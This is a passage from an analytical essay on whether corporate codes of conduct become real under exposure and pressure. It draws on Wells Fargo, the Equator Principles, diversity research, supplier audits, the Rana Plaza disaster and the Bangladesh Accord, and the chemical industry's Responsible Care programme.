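Someone who believes in collapse can reply to this objection that the promise under study was Enron's, and it ended. A code that another company adopted in 2003 was a new promise that nobody had yet exposed as hollow. It belongs in the industry-wide count, but it is little evidence of how long a company can keep a promise that outsiders know to be empty.

Congress also required companies, under Section 406, to disclose promptly when they change their code or waive it for a senior financial officer. Enron's directors had been able to waive their rules for Fastow without plainly telling shareholders. *In Search of Effective Ethics and Compliance Programs* (2014) recounts that the same Act told the body that writes federal sentencing guidelines to make sure they were strong enough to deter corporate crime. None of this guarantees honest conduct, but the disclosure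 rule makes it harder for a company to waive its code quietly, as Enron did.

Exposure may also change how other companies behave. In *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, companies cut their chemical releases by 12.7 per cent relative to a control group after another company in their industry faced an environmental lawsuit. They also disclosed more about their pollution. The lawsuits concerned pollution rather than empty promises, so this is only indirect evidence that exposing one company's hollow policy makes others take theirs seriously. Sometimes an industry abandons a shared structure, as banks did with their climate alliance in 2025, though exposure was not the only pressure on them.

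The reply still allows a narrower claim, that exposure ends a company's hollow promise once the company is caught breaking it. The case of the American bank Wells Fargo is difficult to reconcile even with that claim. The bank had a code of ethics, but to meet aggressive sales targets, its branch staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. As in the life insurer's case, the rule forbade something profitable and the victims were customers. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in December 2013. The bank dismissed some employees but kept the targets for almost three more years, until regulators fined it $185 million in September 2016 over as many as two million unauthorised accounts.

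Customers reacted by opening 44 per cent fewer current accounts that October than a year earlier, but most existing customers stayed. The chief executive resigned, and the bank scrapped the sales targets but kept its code of ethics.

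## The case that hollow commitments become real

In 2018, after the accounts scandal, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it had repaired its governance and risk controls. The Fed lifted the limit in June 2025, more than eleven years after the *Los Angeles Times* first reported on the sales pressure. If the Fed judged the repairs correctly, rules that staff had once ignored now have some force. People who expect recoupling think this can also happen with much less coercion, because a public promise gives staff and critics something to hold a company to.

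### Promises a company cannot yet keep

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a gap between what a company says about its social responsibility and what it does is not necessarily bad, and that aspirational talk can bring about improvement even if the company never fully lives up to it. Such talk covers the goals, ideals and self-descriptions that a company "cannot yet live up to", as Penttilä puts it in *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*.

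The battery maker shows how this might work. Before the company has a safety code, a technician who wants more testing has to persuade her manager that it is worth the money. Once the code promises customers that every batch will be tested, she can ask why the company isn't keeping that promise, and so can the retailer. Her manager can still refuse, but he now has to defend a broken promise, which is harder than turning down a suggestion.

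Some managers see their own statements this way. Lisa Koep interviewed corporate responsibility staff in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*. People who write such statements have a reason to think well of them, so it helps to follow one promise over several years.

### Banks and the Equator Principles

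In the early 2000s, campaign groups attacked four large banks, ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB, over the projects they financed. The Rainforest Action Network, for example, campaigned against Citigroup's lending for logging and fossil fuels. In June 2003 the four banks and six others launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for project finance. Project finance is lending to a single large project, such as a dam or a mine, that repays the loan from its own income. Banks that sign promise to assess and manage the social and environmental risks of these projects.

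By May 2012, 77 institutions had signed the Equator Principles. Signing was easy, and so was avoiding what the Principles required. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) report that a banker told them banks relabelled project loans as corporate loans, which the Principles did not cover. A consultant described new intermediate risk categories that kept projects out of the strictest one. Another banker had met staff at a signatory who were surprised to learn that it had to train its project finance staff on environmental issues.

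Haack and colleagues carried out 42 interviews and analysed more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. In the early years the banks talked mainly about how many of them had signed, while campaign groups asked whether any were following the rules. From about 2007 the banks increasingly talked about training, public reporting and internal policies, often in terms close to their critics' own.

Haack and colleagues call the process behind this change moral entrapment. A bank that has publicly endorsed a standard cannot easily dismiss a critic who quotes it, so the bank promises to do better. The critic can then check that promise too. Managers may also start to match their conduct to their words to avoid embarrassment. This leads to creeping commitment, in which a bank takes on more obligations than it meant to when it signed.

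The banks also had to hire or appoint people to apply the Principles. Several interviewees compared the standard to a Trojan horse, because it brought in specialists who then pressed for environmental rules in other kinds of lending. Colleagues who cared mainly about profit resisted, and some of the specialists worked with campaigners to overcome that resistance. Bankers whose employers had not signed evidently saw signing as more than an empty gesture, since one reason they gave for staying out was that the Principles "may get out of control".

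All this is evidence about how banks talked, and Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of change inside individual banks. The share of negative press articles fell from 65 per cent in 2004 to 31 per cent in 2010, but either better lending or better public relations could have caused that. One campaigner said that the banks would resist a demand and then, some years later, offer something similar but "very much watered down".

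Later evidence is mixed. Most of the banks that lent money for the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux opposed in 2016, had signed the Principles. After the protests, the signatories tightened the rules on consulting indigenous peoples in rich countries. Moral entrapment may have influenced Citigroup, which helped found the scheme, for twenty years, but it was one of four large American banks that left in March 2024.

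### A school and a government agency

Two studies from 2010 followed the work itself, and in both a rule that had been mostly for show began to govern it.

*The Myth Incarnate*, by the sociologist Tim Hallett, describes two years of observation at an elementary school in a large American city. The city's schools were officially committed to "accountability", meaning that teachers would follow common standards and answer for results, but teachers at this school still ran their classrooms as they saw fit. The school then hired a principal with a mandate to enforce accountability, and she began visiting classrooms and checking how teachers taught, graded and kept order.

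The teachers called what followed "turmoil". They had lost their routines and no longer knew what counted as doing the job well, which Hallett called epistemic distress. They remembered the years before the principal arrived as more orderly than those years had been, and they organised against her. The rule had become real, but Hallett's study does not show that the children learned more. Meyer and Rowan had argued that decoupling protects useful work from unsuitable rules, and the turmoil is roughly what they would have expected once that protection was gone.

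In *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency was supposed to allocate money by formula, but its older managers, whose careers had begun under communism, preferred to use their own judgement and kept up the formulas for outsiders to see. To do the calculations, the agency hired younger people with the right training, who believed in the method. As they grew in number and rose to more senior posts, the agency began to use the formulas to allocate the money.

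The principal imposed the change with backing from outside the school. At the agency, the pressure came from specialists whom the old managers had hired to keep up a pretence. In both cases newcomers made the rule real, and the people who had been ignoring it did not change their minds. This suggests that a company's hiring may be a better guide to the future of its code than its statements are.

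Neither change followed a public scandal, so these cases show that recoupling can happen, but not that exposure causes it. Each case is also a single organisation that drew interest because its rules began to affect what it did. Many other agencies may have hired young economists who did the calculations for thirty years and never influenced a budget.

### Diversity measures in 708 workplaces

Evidence from a larger group of organisations comes from Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*. They combined federal records on the workforces of 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each had adopted various diversity measures. They then estimated how the odds that a manager was a white woman, a black woman or a black man changed after a measure came in:

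| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan, with yearly goals | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
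| Mentoring programmes | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The percentages look larger than the changes they describe. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of managers. "Management" also includes quite junior managers, so the figures do not show who reached the top.

Plans, committees and full-time staff all make somebody responsible for progress on diversity. Kalev and colleagues argue that where that job is shared by everyone and is nobody's main job, managers drop it when they have production quotas to meet. Assigning responsibility also helped white women gain more from training and black women gain more from mentoring, and it reduced the harm that networking programmes did to black men's chances.

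Some of the plans resembled aspirational talk. Kalev and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jonathan Leonard of 3,091 federal contractors, which had to set hiring goals. The goals were wildly optimistic and almost no employer met them, yet they had a positive effect on hiring. A researcher who checked only whether each company had met its goals would have missed that effect.

The same data are some of the better evidence that scrutiny itself can change conduct. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds of a manager being a white woman rose by about 15 per cent, with smaller gains for black women and black men. After a federal compliance review, the odds rose by about 8 per cent for both white women and black men. Edelman found that judges increasingly accepted employers' procedures without examining whether they worked, but being sued may have frightened some employers into changing whom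 they promoted.

The method compares each workplace with itself over time, so workplaces that had always been keener on diversity do not distort the results. But if an employer set up a committee in the year its directors began to care about diversity, the method cannot separate the committee's effect from that of the directors' new interest.

Specialists can also keep a programme going when outside pressure weakens. In *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, Kelly and Dobbin describe how federal enforcement in the 1970s led employers to hire antidiscrimination specialists. When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, the specialists defended their programmes as good for business and later presented them as diversity management. These programmes have faced a harder test since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 1965 order behind the contractors'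 plans and the government began to attack diversity programmes. Several large companies have closed or renamed theirs.

### Talk as a substitute for action

Critics of the recoupling argument reply that a promise can reduce the pressure on a company. BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors banks, complained that the Equator banks claimed to follow a "gold standard" while financing tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling. On this view, the Principles gave banks a respectable answer to their critics and made it easier to keep lending.

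A defender could say that without the Principles, the banks would have financed the same power plants and campaigners would have had no text to quote. That may be true, but it is hard to test because nearly all the large lenders signed within a few years, leaving few similar banks for comparison.

Staff may also stop listening. According to *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), managers who talk up their company's responsibility attract the attention of employees, who notice the gap between talk and practice. If managers keep repeating the same talk, employees disengage. Improvement requires talk that leaves room for open disagreement. The cynical employees MacLean, Litzky and Holderness surveyed in drug and finance companies fit the pattern of disengagement. At the battery maker, much would depend on whether the technician could raise the missing tests without damaging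 her career.

The people who demand a promise may not want it kept either. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) question the usual assumption that policymakers sincerely support the practices they promote. If a minister only needs to appear to have acted, a company can satisfy them with a document. Moral entrapment then fails, because it depends on someone continuing to quote the promise. In the cocoa industry, campaigners quoted the Harkin–Engel Protocol for years, but the politicians who could have revived the labelling law accepted new deadlines instead.

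### When compliance works against the goal

Wijen's objection would apply even if every company kept its word, because the uniform rules that prevent cheating often fit local conditions poorly. Some producers break the rules through inattention or ignorance, so the designers of a standard also give them "best practices" to copy. Copying them also discourages producers from thinking about the purpose of the rules.

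Suppose a coffee standard protects rivers by requiring every farm to leave ten metres of land unplanted beside any stream. On a flat farm, five metres might be enough. On a steep one, soil washes across the strip, and terraces would protect the river better. But the inspector measures the strip, so the farmer pays for that and cannot afford terraces. Stricter inspection would increase compliance but leave the river muddier than if the farmer could choose how to protect it.

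Wijen offers a theory and illustrates it with existing research, which is inconclusive. Some studies of sustainability standards found benefits, while others found little effect or worse results among companies that had adopted them. A rule could also fail for a simpler reason, such as requiring too little. The trade-off is weakest where the link between the rule and the result is well understood. For example, testing every battery for overheating is unlikely to make the batteries more dangerous.

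He also suggests that designers can soften the trade-off by writing the main rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging producers to adopt the goal as their own, and developing versions of a standard for unusual local conditions. The diversity study gives this some support. The measures with the broadest benefits put a person or committee in charge of a goal and left them to work out what was holding people back in that workplace. Standard training courses did little, although they are much easier for an outsider to verify.

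If outsiders let a company decide how to meet a goal, it may do the job better, or it may use the freedom to do nothing. Haack and colleagues favoured leniency at the start, because easy entry brought in many banks that campaigners could then press to do more. That advice makes sense only if somebody keeps pressing and leaving would hurt the banks.

### Where recoupling is most likely

The clearest changes in conduct came at the school, the agency and the workplaces with somebody responsible for diversity. The Equator banks faced the longest public campaign, but the evidence about their conduct is the thinnest. Taken together, the cases support recoupling under these conditions:

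- *Somebody inside has the job of making the promise true, and enough power to do it.* The federal rules for contractors called for an officer with authority, resources and access to top management. A specialist without these may produce only reports. Safety staff at AI companies could fill this role.
- *Outside pressure lasts for years.* The banks took about four years to begin talking about how they carried out the Principles, and campaigners were still pressing them long afterwards. Regulators can supply this pressure too, as Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found at American industrial plants.
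- *The promise is hard to escape.* A bank that could relabel a loan did not have to change it. An employee who wants to object needs wording that plainly covers the case in front of her.
- *Keeping the promise does not threaten the main business.* Project finance was a small part of most Equator banks' work, and a diversity committee costs little. The life insurer's compliance office, by contrast, would have had to stop agents from making profitable sales. None of these studies shows a company giving up a large share of its income because critics quoted its own words back to it.

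## Supplier codes of conduct: what thirty years of exposure changed

Most clothing and shoe brands buy from factories they do not own. Since the early 1990s they have given those factories codes of conduct covering pay, working hours, child labour and safety. Following these rules threatens the main business more than setting up a diversity committee does, because brands bought from Indonesia or Bangladesh in large part to keep costs low. For about twenty years the codes received little scrutiny apart from publicity and company-paid audits, so the industry is a good test of what those two can achieve by themselves.

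### Nike from its first code to its factory list

Nike wrote its code in 1992 and set up a compliance department in 1996, according to the Fair Labor Association's *Nike, Inc. Assessment for Accreditation*. An early version of the code relied heavily on contractors to certify their own compliance and keep documents that Nike or its auditor could ask to see.

Criticism began at about the same time. In 1992 *Harper's* published an article by the labour activist Jeff Ballinger about the workers who made Nike's shoes in Indonesia. CBS followed in 1993, and several newspapers and magazines in 1994. In November 1997 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about an audit that Nike had commissioned from the accountants Ernst & Young at a Vietnamese shoe factory. According to Auburn University's case study of Nike, the auditors had found unacceptable exposure to chemicals and workers who were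 ill because of it. The public learned of these findings only because somebody leaked the report.

Nike's chairman, Phil Knight, answered critics in a speech on 12 May 1998, described in Stanford University's *The Nike Controversy*. He admitted that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". His six-point plan included independent monitoring, higher minimum ages and formal targets for working conditions, according to Branding Strategy Insider's *Social Responsibility*.

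That same year Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike for false advertising over its statements about its factories. Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million. It published no responsibility reports for its 2002 and 2003 financial years. In Nike's *Corporate Responsibility Report* (2004), which came out in April 2005, Knight blamed the lawsuit for the gap. With the report, Nike published the names and locations of the more than 700 factories that made its products, which Nike (2005) called a first for its industry.

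Nike published its factory list thirteen years after its code. Unions and campaigners now knew which factories to look at, though the list did not by itself improve any of them. Nike also conceded in the report that wages, working hours, harassment and restrictions on joining a union were still problems across its supply chain.

*Rules without Rights*, by the sociologist Tim Bartley, describes how the code worked at Yue Yuen, a huge shoe manufacturer in south China that supplied Nike, Adidas and Reebok. When the brands first sent auditors, managers falsified records and coached workers in what to say. As the scrutiny continued, managers replaced toxic glues with safer ones and opened counselling rooms for workers with grievances. In 2014, more than 40,000 workers went on strike for ten days because they had discovered Yue Yuen was not making the social insurance payments that Chinese law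 required.

Yue Yuen put some of the rules into practice but not others. Changing the glue is largely a one-off expense, and an auditor can smell the difference. Social insurance costs money every month for every worker, and underpayment is hard to spot on a factory tour. Bartley concludes that private rules of this kind are more than empty ceremony but do not reliably lead to improvement.

### What publicity did for wages in Indonesia

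The best evidence that publicity alone can change conduct comes from the years before Nike's 1998 promises. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) used data on Indonesian factories to study how wages and jobs changed where campaigners had focused their efforts. *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (2005), an earlier article from the same research, compares foreign-owned or exporting clothing and shoe factories that campaigners and the press had singled out in some districts with similar factories elsewhere in Indonesia. Between 1990 and 1996, real wages for production workers rose 20 to 25 per cent more at the targeted factories. Skilled workers' wages showed no such effect, as would be expected if the campaigns caused the increase, because the campaigns were about the lowest-paid workers.

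The higher wages reduced investment and profits at the targeted factories and made the smaller ones more likely to close. But Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

Indonesian employers faced legal pressure to raise wages as well as publicity. The United States was threatening to withdraw Indonesia's trade privileges over labour rights, and the Indonesian government responded by raising the minimum wage by almost 150 per cent in dollar terms over the same six years. The minimum wage applied everywhere, so it cannot by itself explain why wages rose faster in the targeted districts. It may still have contributed, because many factories ignored it and the campaigns may have pushed the targeted ones to comply.

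Wages are also unusually easy for outsiders to check. A reporter can ask a worker what she earned last month and compare it with the legal minimum, but somebody has to go into the factory to find out whether a staircase is wide enough for workers to escape a fire.

### How a social audit works

Brands usually send a social auditor, who checks a factory against a code of conduct in much the same way as a financial auditor checks accounts. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal campaign group in Berlin, sets out the steps in ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, using the example of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme run by European retailers and brands:

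1. The factory fills in a questionnaire about itself.
2. Auditors visit, meet the managers, walk round the building, interview managers and workers, and read the files.
3. They discuss their findings with the managers before they leave.
4. They write a report with photographs, which goes into a database that the scheme's members can search.
5. A factory that falls short has to correct the problems and receive another visit. The results stay valid for three years.

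Either the factory or one of its customers hires the auditor. The factory wants to pass because it needs the orders, and the customer may want it to pass because it needs the goods. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors reported more pollution when factories no longer chose and paid them.

Even an honest auditor sees only what is there on the day of the visit. *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022) describes a 14-year-old girl at an Indian spinning mill whom supervisors locked in a room with other teenage workers until the auditors had gone. Broach works for Transparentem, a nonprofit that has found evidence of such deception at nearly 20 factories and mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, though several of them denied it. Managers forged pay slips and told workers how to answer questions. Some workers lied without much prompting, because they could lose their jobs if the factory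 failed the audit and lost its orders.

### What the companies' own records show

Few outsiders have seen enough audit reports to judge whether the system works. Richard Locke, an American political scientist, persuaded Nike, HP and other companies to open their files. His book *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013) draws on these records, access to more than 120 factories, and 700 interviews in 14 countries. He concluded that codes of conduct, supplier training and government regulation each do too little alone, and that workers need a combination of them.

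Locke and his colleagues visited and compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had similar audit scores. Workers at one earned more and had a say in how they worked and whether they did overtime, while workers at the other had little control over either. Locke also traced some violations to the brands. When a buyer changes an order late but keeps the delivery date, the factory has little choice but to demand overtime that the buyer's code forbids.

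Some suppliers improve. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) analysed thousands of audits in 66 countries and found that suppliers were more likely to improve where they faced outside pressure in their own country, such as from the press and campaign groups. They were also more likely to improve when the buyer took a cooperative approach and the auditors were highly trained. But Hugill and her colleagues had to measure improvement by audit results, and a factory can raise its score by getting better at hiding violations.

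Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of labour relations at Cornell University, and his team examined 40,458 audits and reported in The Conversation that about 45 per cent relied on falsified or unreliable information. The team looked at 31,652 audits from China and India over seven years, and more than half were unreliable. The rest came from 11 other countries, and the figures imply that fewer than a third of those audits were unreliable.

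An audit counted as unreliable if the information from the factory appeared to be false or inconsistent. An audit based on well-forged records would count as reliable, so the true share of unreliable audits may be higher. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, as one would expect if factories were hiding violations. A brand that averaged all its audits would think its suppliers treated workers better than they did.

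*Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that brands have trouble learning from their own programmes. It builds on Wijen's idea of an opaque field, where outsiders struggle to see what organisations do and what causes what. Suppose a factory that sells to fifteen brands receives fifteen slightly different codes and a stream of auditors, from whom it hides its real time sheets. If working hours then fall, no brand can tell whether the cause was its own code, another brand's code, a new law or a shortage of workers.

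Kuruvilla and colleagues tested this with data from a clothing supplier and a home-products retailer. According to a summary in Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, Chinese factories with higher audit scores did not have fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay and social insurance. Factories that had supplied the buyer for longer or sold it more of their output did not have fewer violations either. Foreign-owned, larger and more remote factories did, but those traits did not result from the buyer's programme.

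The same code can therefore show both kinds of decoupling at once, because the factory breaks the rules on hours while the brand carries out every audit it promised without improving conditions. The brand's compliance staff may be sincere, and could go decades without discovering that the audits aren't helping workers.

### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building on the outskirts of Dhaka, Bangladesh, with shops and a bank on the lower floors and garment factories above. It had a permit for commercial use only, and its owner had altered it illegally to fit in more factories. On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared in the walls, and the shops and the bank closed. *Thirteen years on*, by the global union federation IndustriALL, reports that garment workers who raised the alarm were told the building was safe. They went back to work the next morning, and the building collapsed. At least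 1,134 people died, most of them women, and about 2,500 were injured.

Ten months earlier, an affiliate of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had audited Phantom Apparel, one of the factories in the building, for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative. ECCHR says that the auditors missed child labour, forced overtime and discrimination against women, and that they described the quality of the building's construction as good in their report. In May 2016, ECCHR and several other organisations complained to the German government office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, mediation failed because the two sides disagreed too deeply about what social audits are for, and the office closed the case in June 2018. In *Bangladesh* (2018), TÜV Rheinland replied that the audit had never covered the building's structure.

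If TÜV Rheinland is right, an auditor could do the job properly and still approve a factory in a building that was about to fall down. Brands had reason to know about this gap, because another Bangladeshi garment factory, Spectrum, had collapsed in April 2005, killing more than 60 people.

They had also had a chance to close it. After a fire killed 21 workers at the Garib & Garib factory in February 2010, unions and campaign groups began pressing for independent inspections with public results. Some buyers said they had noticed the risks there and stopped ordering, but they had not told the authorities or the factory's other customers. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, which both took part in the negotiations, describes what happened next. In March 2012 PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger,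 signed an agreement that would take effect once four large buyers had joined. The German retailer Tchibo signed in September. Gap took part in the talks but announced in October that it would run its own programme. In November a fire at the Tazreen factory killed at least 112 people, and still no third buyer signed.

Five days after Rana Plaza collapsed, brands, unions and campaigners met in Geneva. The unions then issued a revised version of the PVH agreement and gave companies until 15 May to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and about 40 companies had joined by the formal signing on 23 May.

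### How the Accord differed from a code

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between brands and trade unions. It changed who inspected the factories, who saw the results, who paid and what happened if a brand broke its word:

| | Typical brand code | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The factory or a customer hires the auditor | Brands and unions jointly appoint a chief inspector, and neither may interfere with the work |
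| Publication | The factory and its customers keep the report private | The inspector publishes the report and any repair plan within six weeks |
| Funding | The factory often pays for the audit and usually for repairs | Brands pay for the inspections, up to $500,000 a year each, and must agree terms that let factories afford repairs |
| Enforcement | The brand decides whether to act | A union can take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce the result |

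Brands also had to warn any factory that refused to make repairs, and eventually stop buying from it. Workers gained the right to refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, which might have saved most of the people who died at Rana Plaza.

The inspectors were not fully independent, because the brands funded them and held half of the company and union seats on the committee that appointed the chief inspector. But unlike in an ordinary audit, no brand could choose its own inspector or suppress a bad report.

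The unions used the arbitration clause in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands for failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

It is harder to say how much the threat of arbitration contributed to the repairs. Gap, Walmart and other North American companies set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which unions could not take to arbitration. Like the Accord, it inspected buildings, published the results and cut off factories that refused to make repairs. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of the repairs. This suggests that engineers' inspections, public reports and the loss of orders prompted much of the repair work. But the Alliance ran alongside the Accord and shared many factories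 with it, so its results cannot clearly show what a less binding agreement would have achieved alone.

The Accord also had gaps. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory it covered, and killed 13 people. The inspectors had not been checking boilers, and the programme added boiler checks later.

The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body in which factory owners share control with brands and unions, took over the inspections in June 2020. By 30 June 2026 inspectors had found 156,325 fire, electrical and structural hazards at the 1,773 factories then in the programme and had verified the repair of 81 per cent of them, according to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Factories say they have dealt with more than a third of the remaining 30,000 or so. Inspectors found almost two in five of all the hazards on follow-up visits, so a single round of inspections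 would have missed many of them.

The agreement has grown. Brands and unions renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023, as International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* records, and it now covers Pakistan too. In September 2026 the International Accord announced that a record 300 brands had signed and that they bought from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers. The current term ends on 31 December 2026 and renews automatically for three years, according to Just Style. But in April IndustriALL was preparing for new negotiations and warned that brands might try to weaken the terms.

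### What happened to wages and jobs

Workers in safer factories can still end up worse off if the owners recover the cost of the improvements from wages. In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) looked for this in Bangladesh's labour force surveys from 2003 to 2016. They compared garment workers with workers in a mix of other industries where pay and conditions had changed in a similar way before Rana Plaza.

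An index of working conditions, which includes safety and benefits other than wages, improved by 0.45 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a worker from the middle of the range to better conditions than two thirds of workers had before. Women's wages at first rose by about 20 per cent relative to the comparison group. By 2015 that gain had disappeared, and in 2016 their wages were 20 to 25 per cent lower than expected from the comparison group. Women were also less likely to have a written contract by then, although the evidence is weaker. Men's wages showed no lasting change.

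Bossavie and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including a minimum wage rise in December 2013, so they could not isolate the Accord's effect. Factories paid for most of the repairs while buyers kept pressing them for lower prices. The Accord required brands to agree terms that made repairs affordable, but that clause, which covered confidential prices, seems to have had less force than the ones on inspection, which produced public reports.

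The effect on jobs is disputed. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, a study from the free-market Mercatus Center, estimates that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 per cent fewer garment workers by 2017. Bossavie and colleagues found a fall in registered factories but no noticeable fall in total garment employment.

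Both could be right, because the Mercatus figures compare Bangladesh with an estimate of what would have happened without the disaster and the campaign. Garment employment had grown by more than 15 per cent a year on average since the early 1980s. If it then levelled off at about four million, many new jobs would never have been created, even if few existing workers lost theirs. The number depends on how long that growth would otherwise have continued, and it might have slowed anyway because the industry was already large by 2013. The estimate is a reason to take the loss of jobs seriously, but a loss of more than a quarter is far from established.

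### From the first code to an enforceable agreement

In the twenty-one years between Nike's code and the Accord, journalists and campaigners exposed one factory after another, and brands responded with more codes and audits. This is much what Power would have predicted, and the chocolate industry responded similarly over child labour.

The months around Rana Plaza suggest that companies finally signed a safety agreement because refusing had become more damaging than signing. The agreement that PVH signed in March 2012 already contained most of the Accord's provisions, and two companies joined it in thirteen months. About forty signed the Accord within a month of the collapse. The fires had already made it plain that their audits were unreliable. After the collapse, though, more than 1,100 people were dead, reporters were finding brands' labels in the rubble, and the unions had a text ready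 with a deadline attached.

Public anger on that scale does not last, and a voluntary programme might have faded with it. The contract let unions hold brands to their promises after press coverage ended, and the brands' orders gave factories a reason to make repairs. But the Accord mainly covers safety, and most of the brands that signed it still rely on their own codes and social audits for wages and working hours.

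## Chemical plants, mines and factories: which kinds of inspection changed conduct

The Accord changed so much about factory inspection at once that it is hard to say which change did most to make the buildings safer. Other industries allow closer comparisons. American chemical plants have reported their toxic emissions every year since 1987, and government inspectors keep records on American mines and workplaces. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed the auditing rules for half of a group of plants and kept the old rules for the rest.

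### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

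The code listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours. It told companies what programmes and staff to have, but let them set their own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association with the chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled nobody in the first ten years.

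*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, reduced pollution. King and Lenox weighted the reported emissions of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies outside it, and they improved more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about the same pace.

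King and Lenox suggest that the code worked as a "smoke screen". If every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell which companies are careless, and a dirty company has good reason to join. But their evidence that members did worse is not firm. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at first, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is more convincing in finding no sign that members improved faster than non-members.

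A further difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble in cutting their pollution were keenest to join, members would do worse than non-members even if the code helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that affect whether a company joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey and Dow joins Responsible Care as a result, its Louisiana plant also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not also make it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

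Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in some tests that members' plants emitted 7 to 9 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme. Their main estimate was an increase of about 5 per cent, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. They later extended the data to 3,278 plants and estimated an average increase of about 15 per cent.

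A safety code could increase pollution if regulators inspected members less often, or if managers treated membership as a substitute for cleaning up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not tell whether either happened. They also studied only the part of the code on pollution. Plant managers may have worked harder on the parts about preventing accidents, since Bhopal was an accident.

### Certification by outsiders from 2005

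By 2002 only 25 per cent of the Responsible Care programme still went beyond what regulations required, down from 87 per cent in 1988, according to Quality Digest, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. That October, the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, responded to Lenox's research by telling a student newspaper that the association had already replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member also had to have an outside auditor certify its management system.

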